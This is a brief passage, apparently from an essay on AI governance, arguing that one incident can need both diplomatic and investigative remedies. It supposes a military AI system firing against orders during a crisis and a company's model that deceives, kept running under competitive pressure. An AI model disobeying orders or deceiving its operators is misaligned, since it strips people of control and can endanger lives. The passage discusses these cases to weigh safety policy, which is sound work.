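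A single case can call for both kinds of remedy. If a military AI system fired against orders during a crisis, the two governments involved would need a hotline, and the one that owned the system would also need to find out why it had disobeyed. A company with a deceptive model could switch it off without anyone else's permission. But if the company knew of warning signs and kept the model running because a rival was about to release a better one, a rule that made both companies stop and investigate would do more good than additional monitoring.
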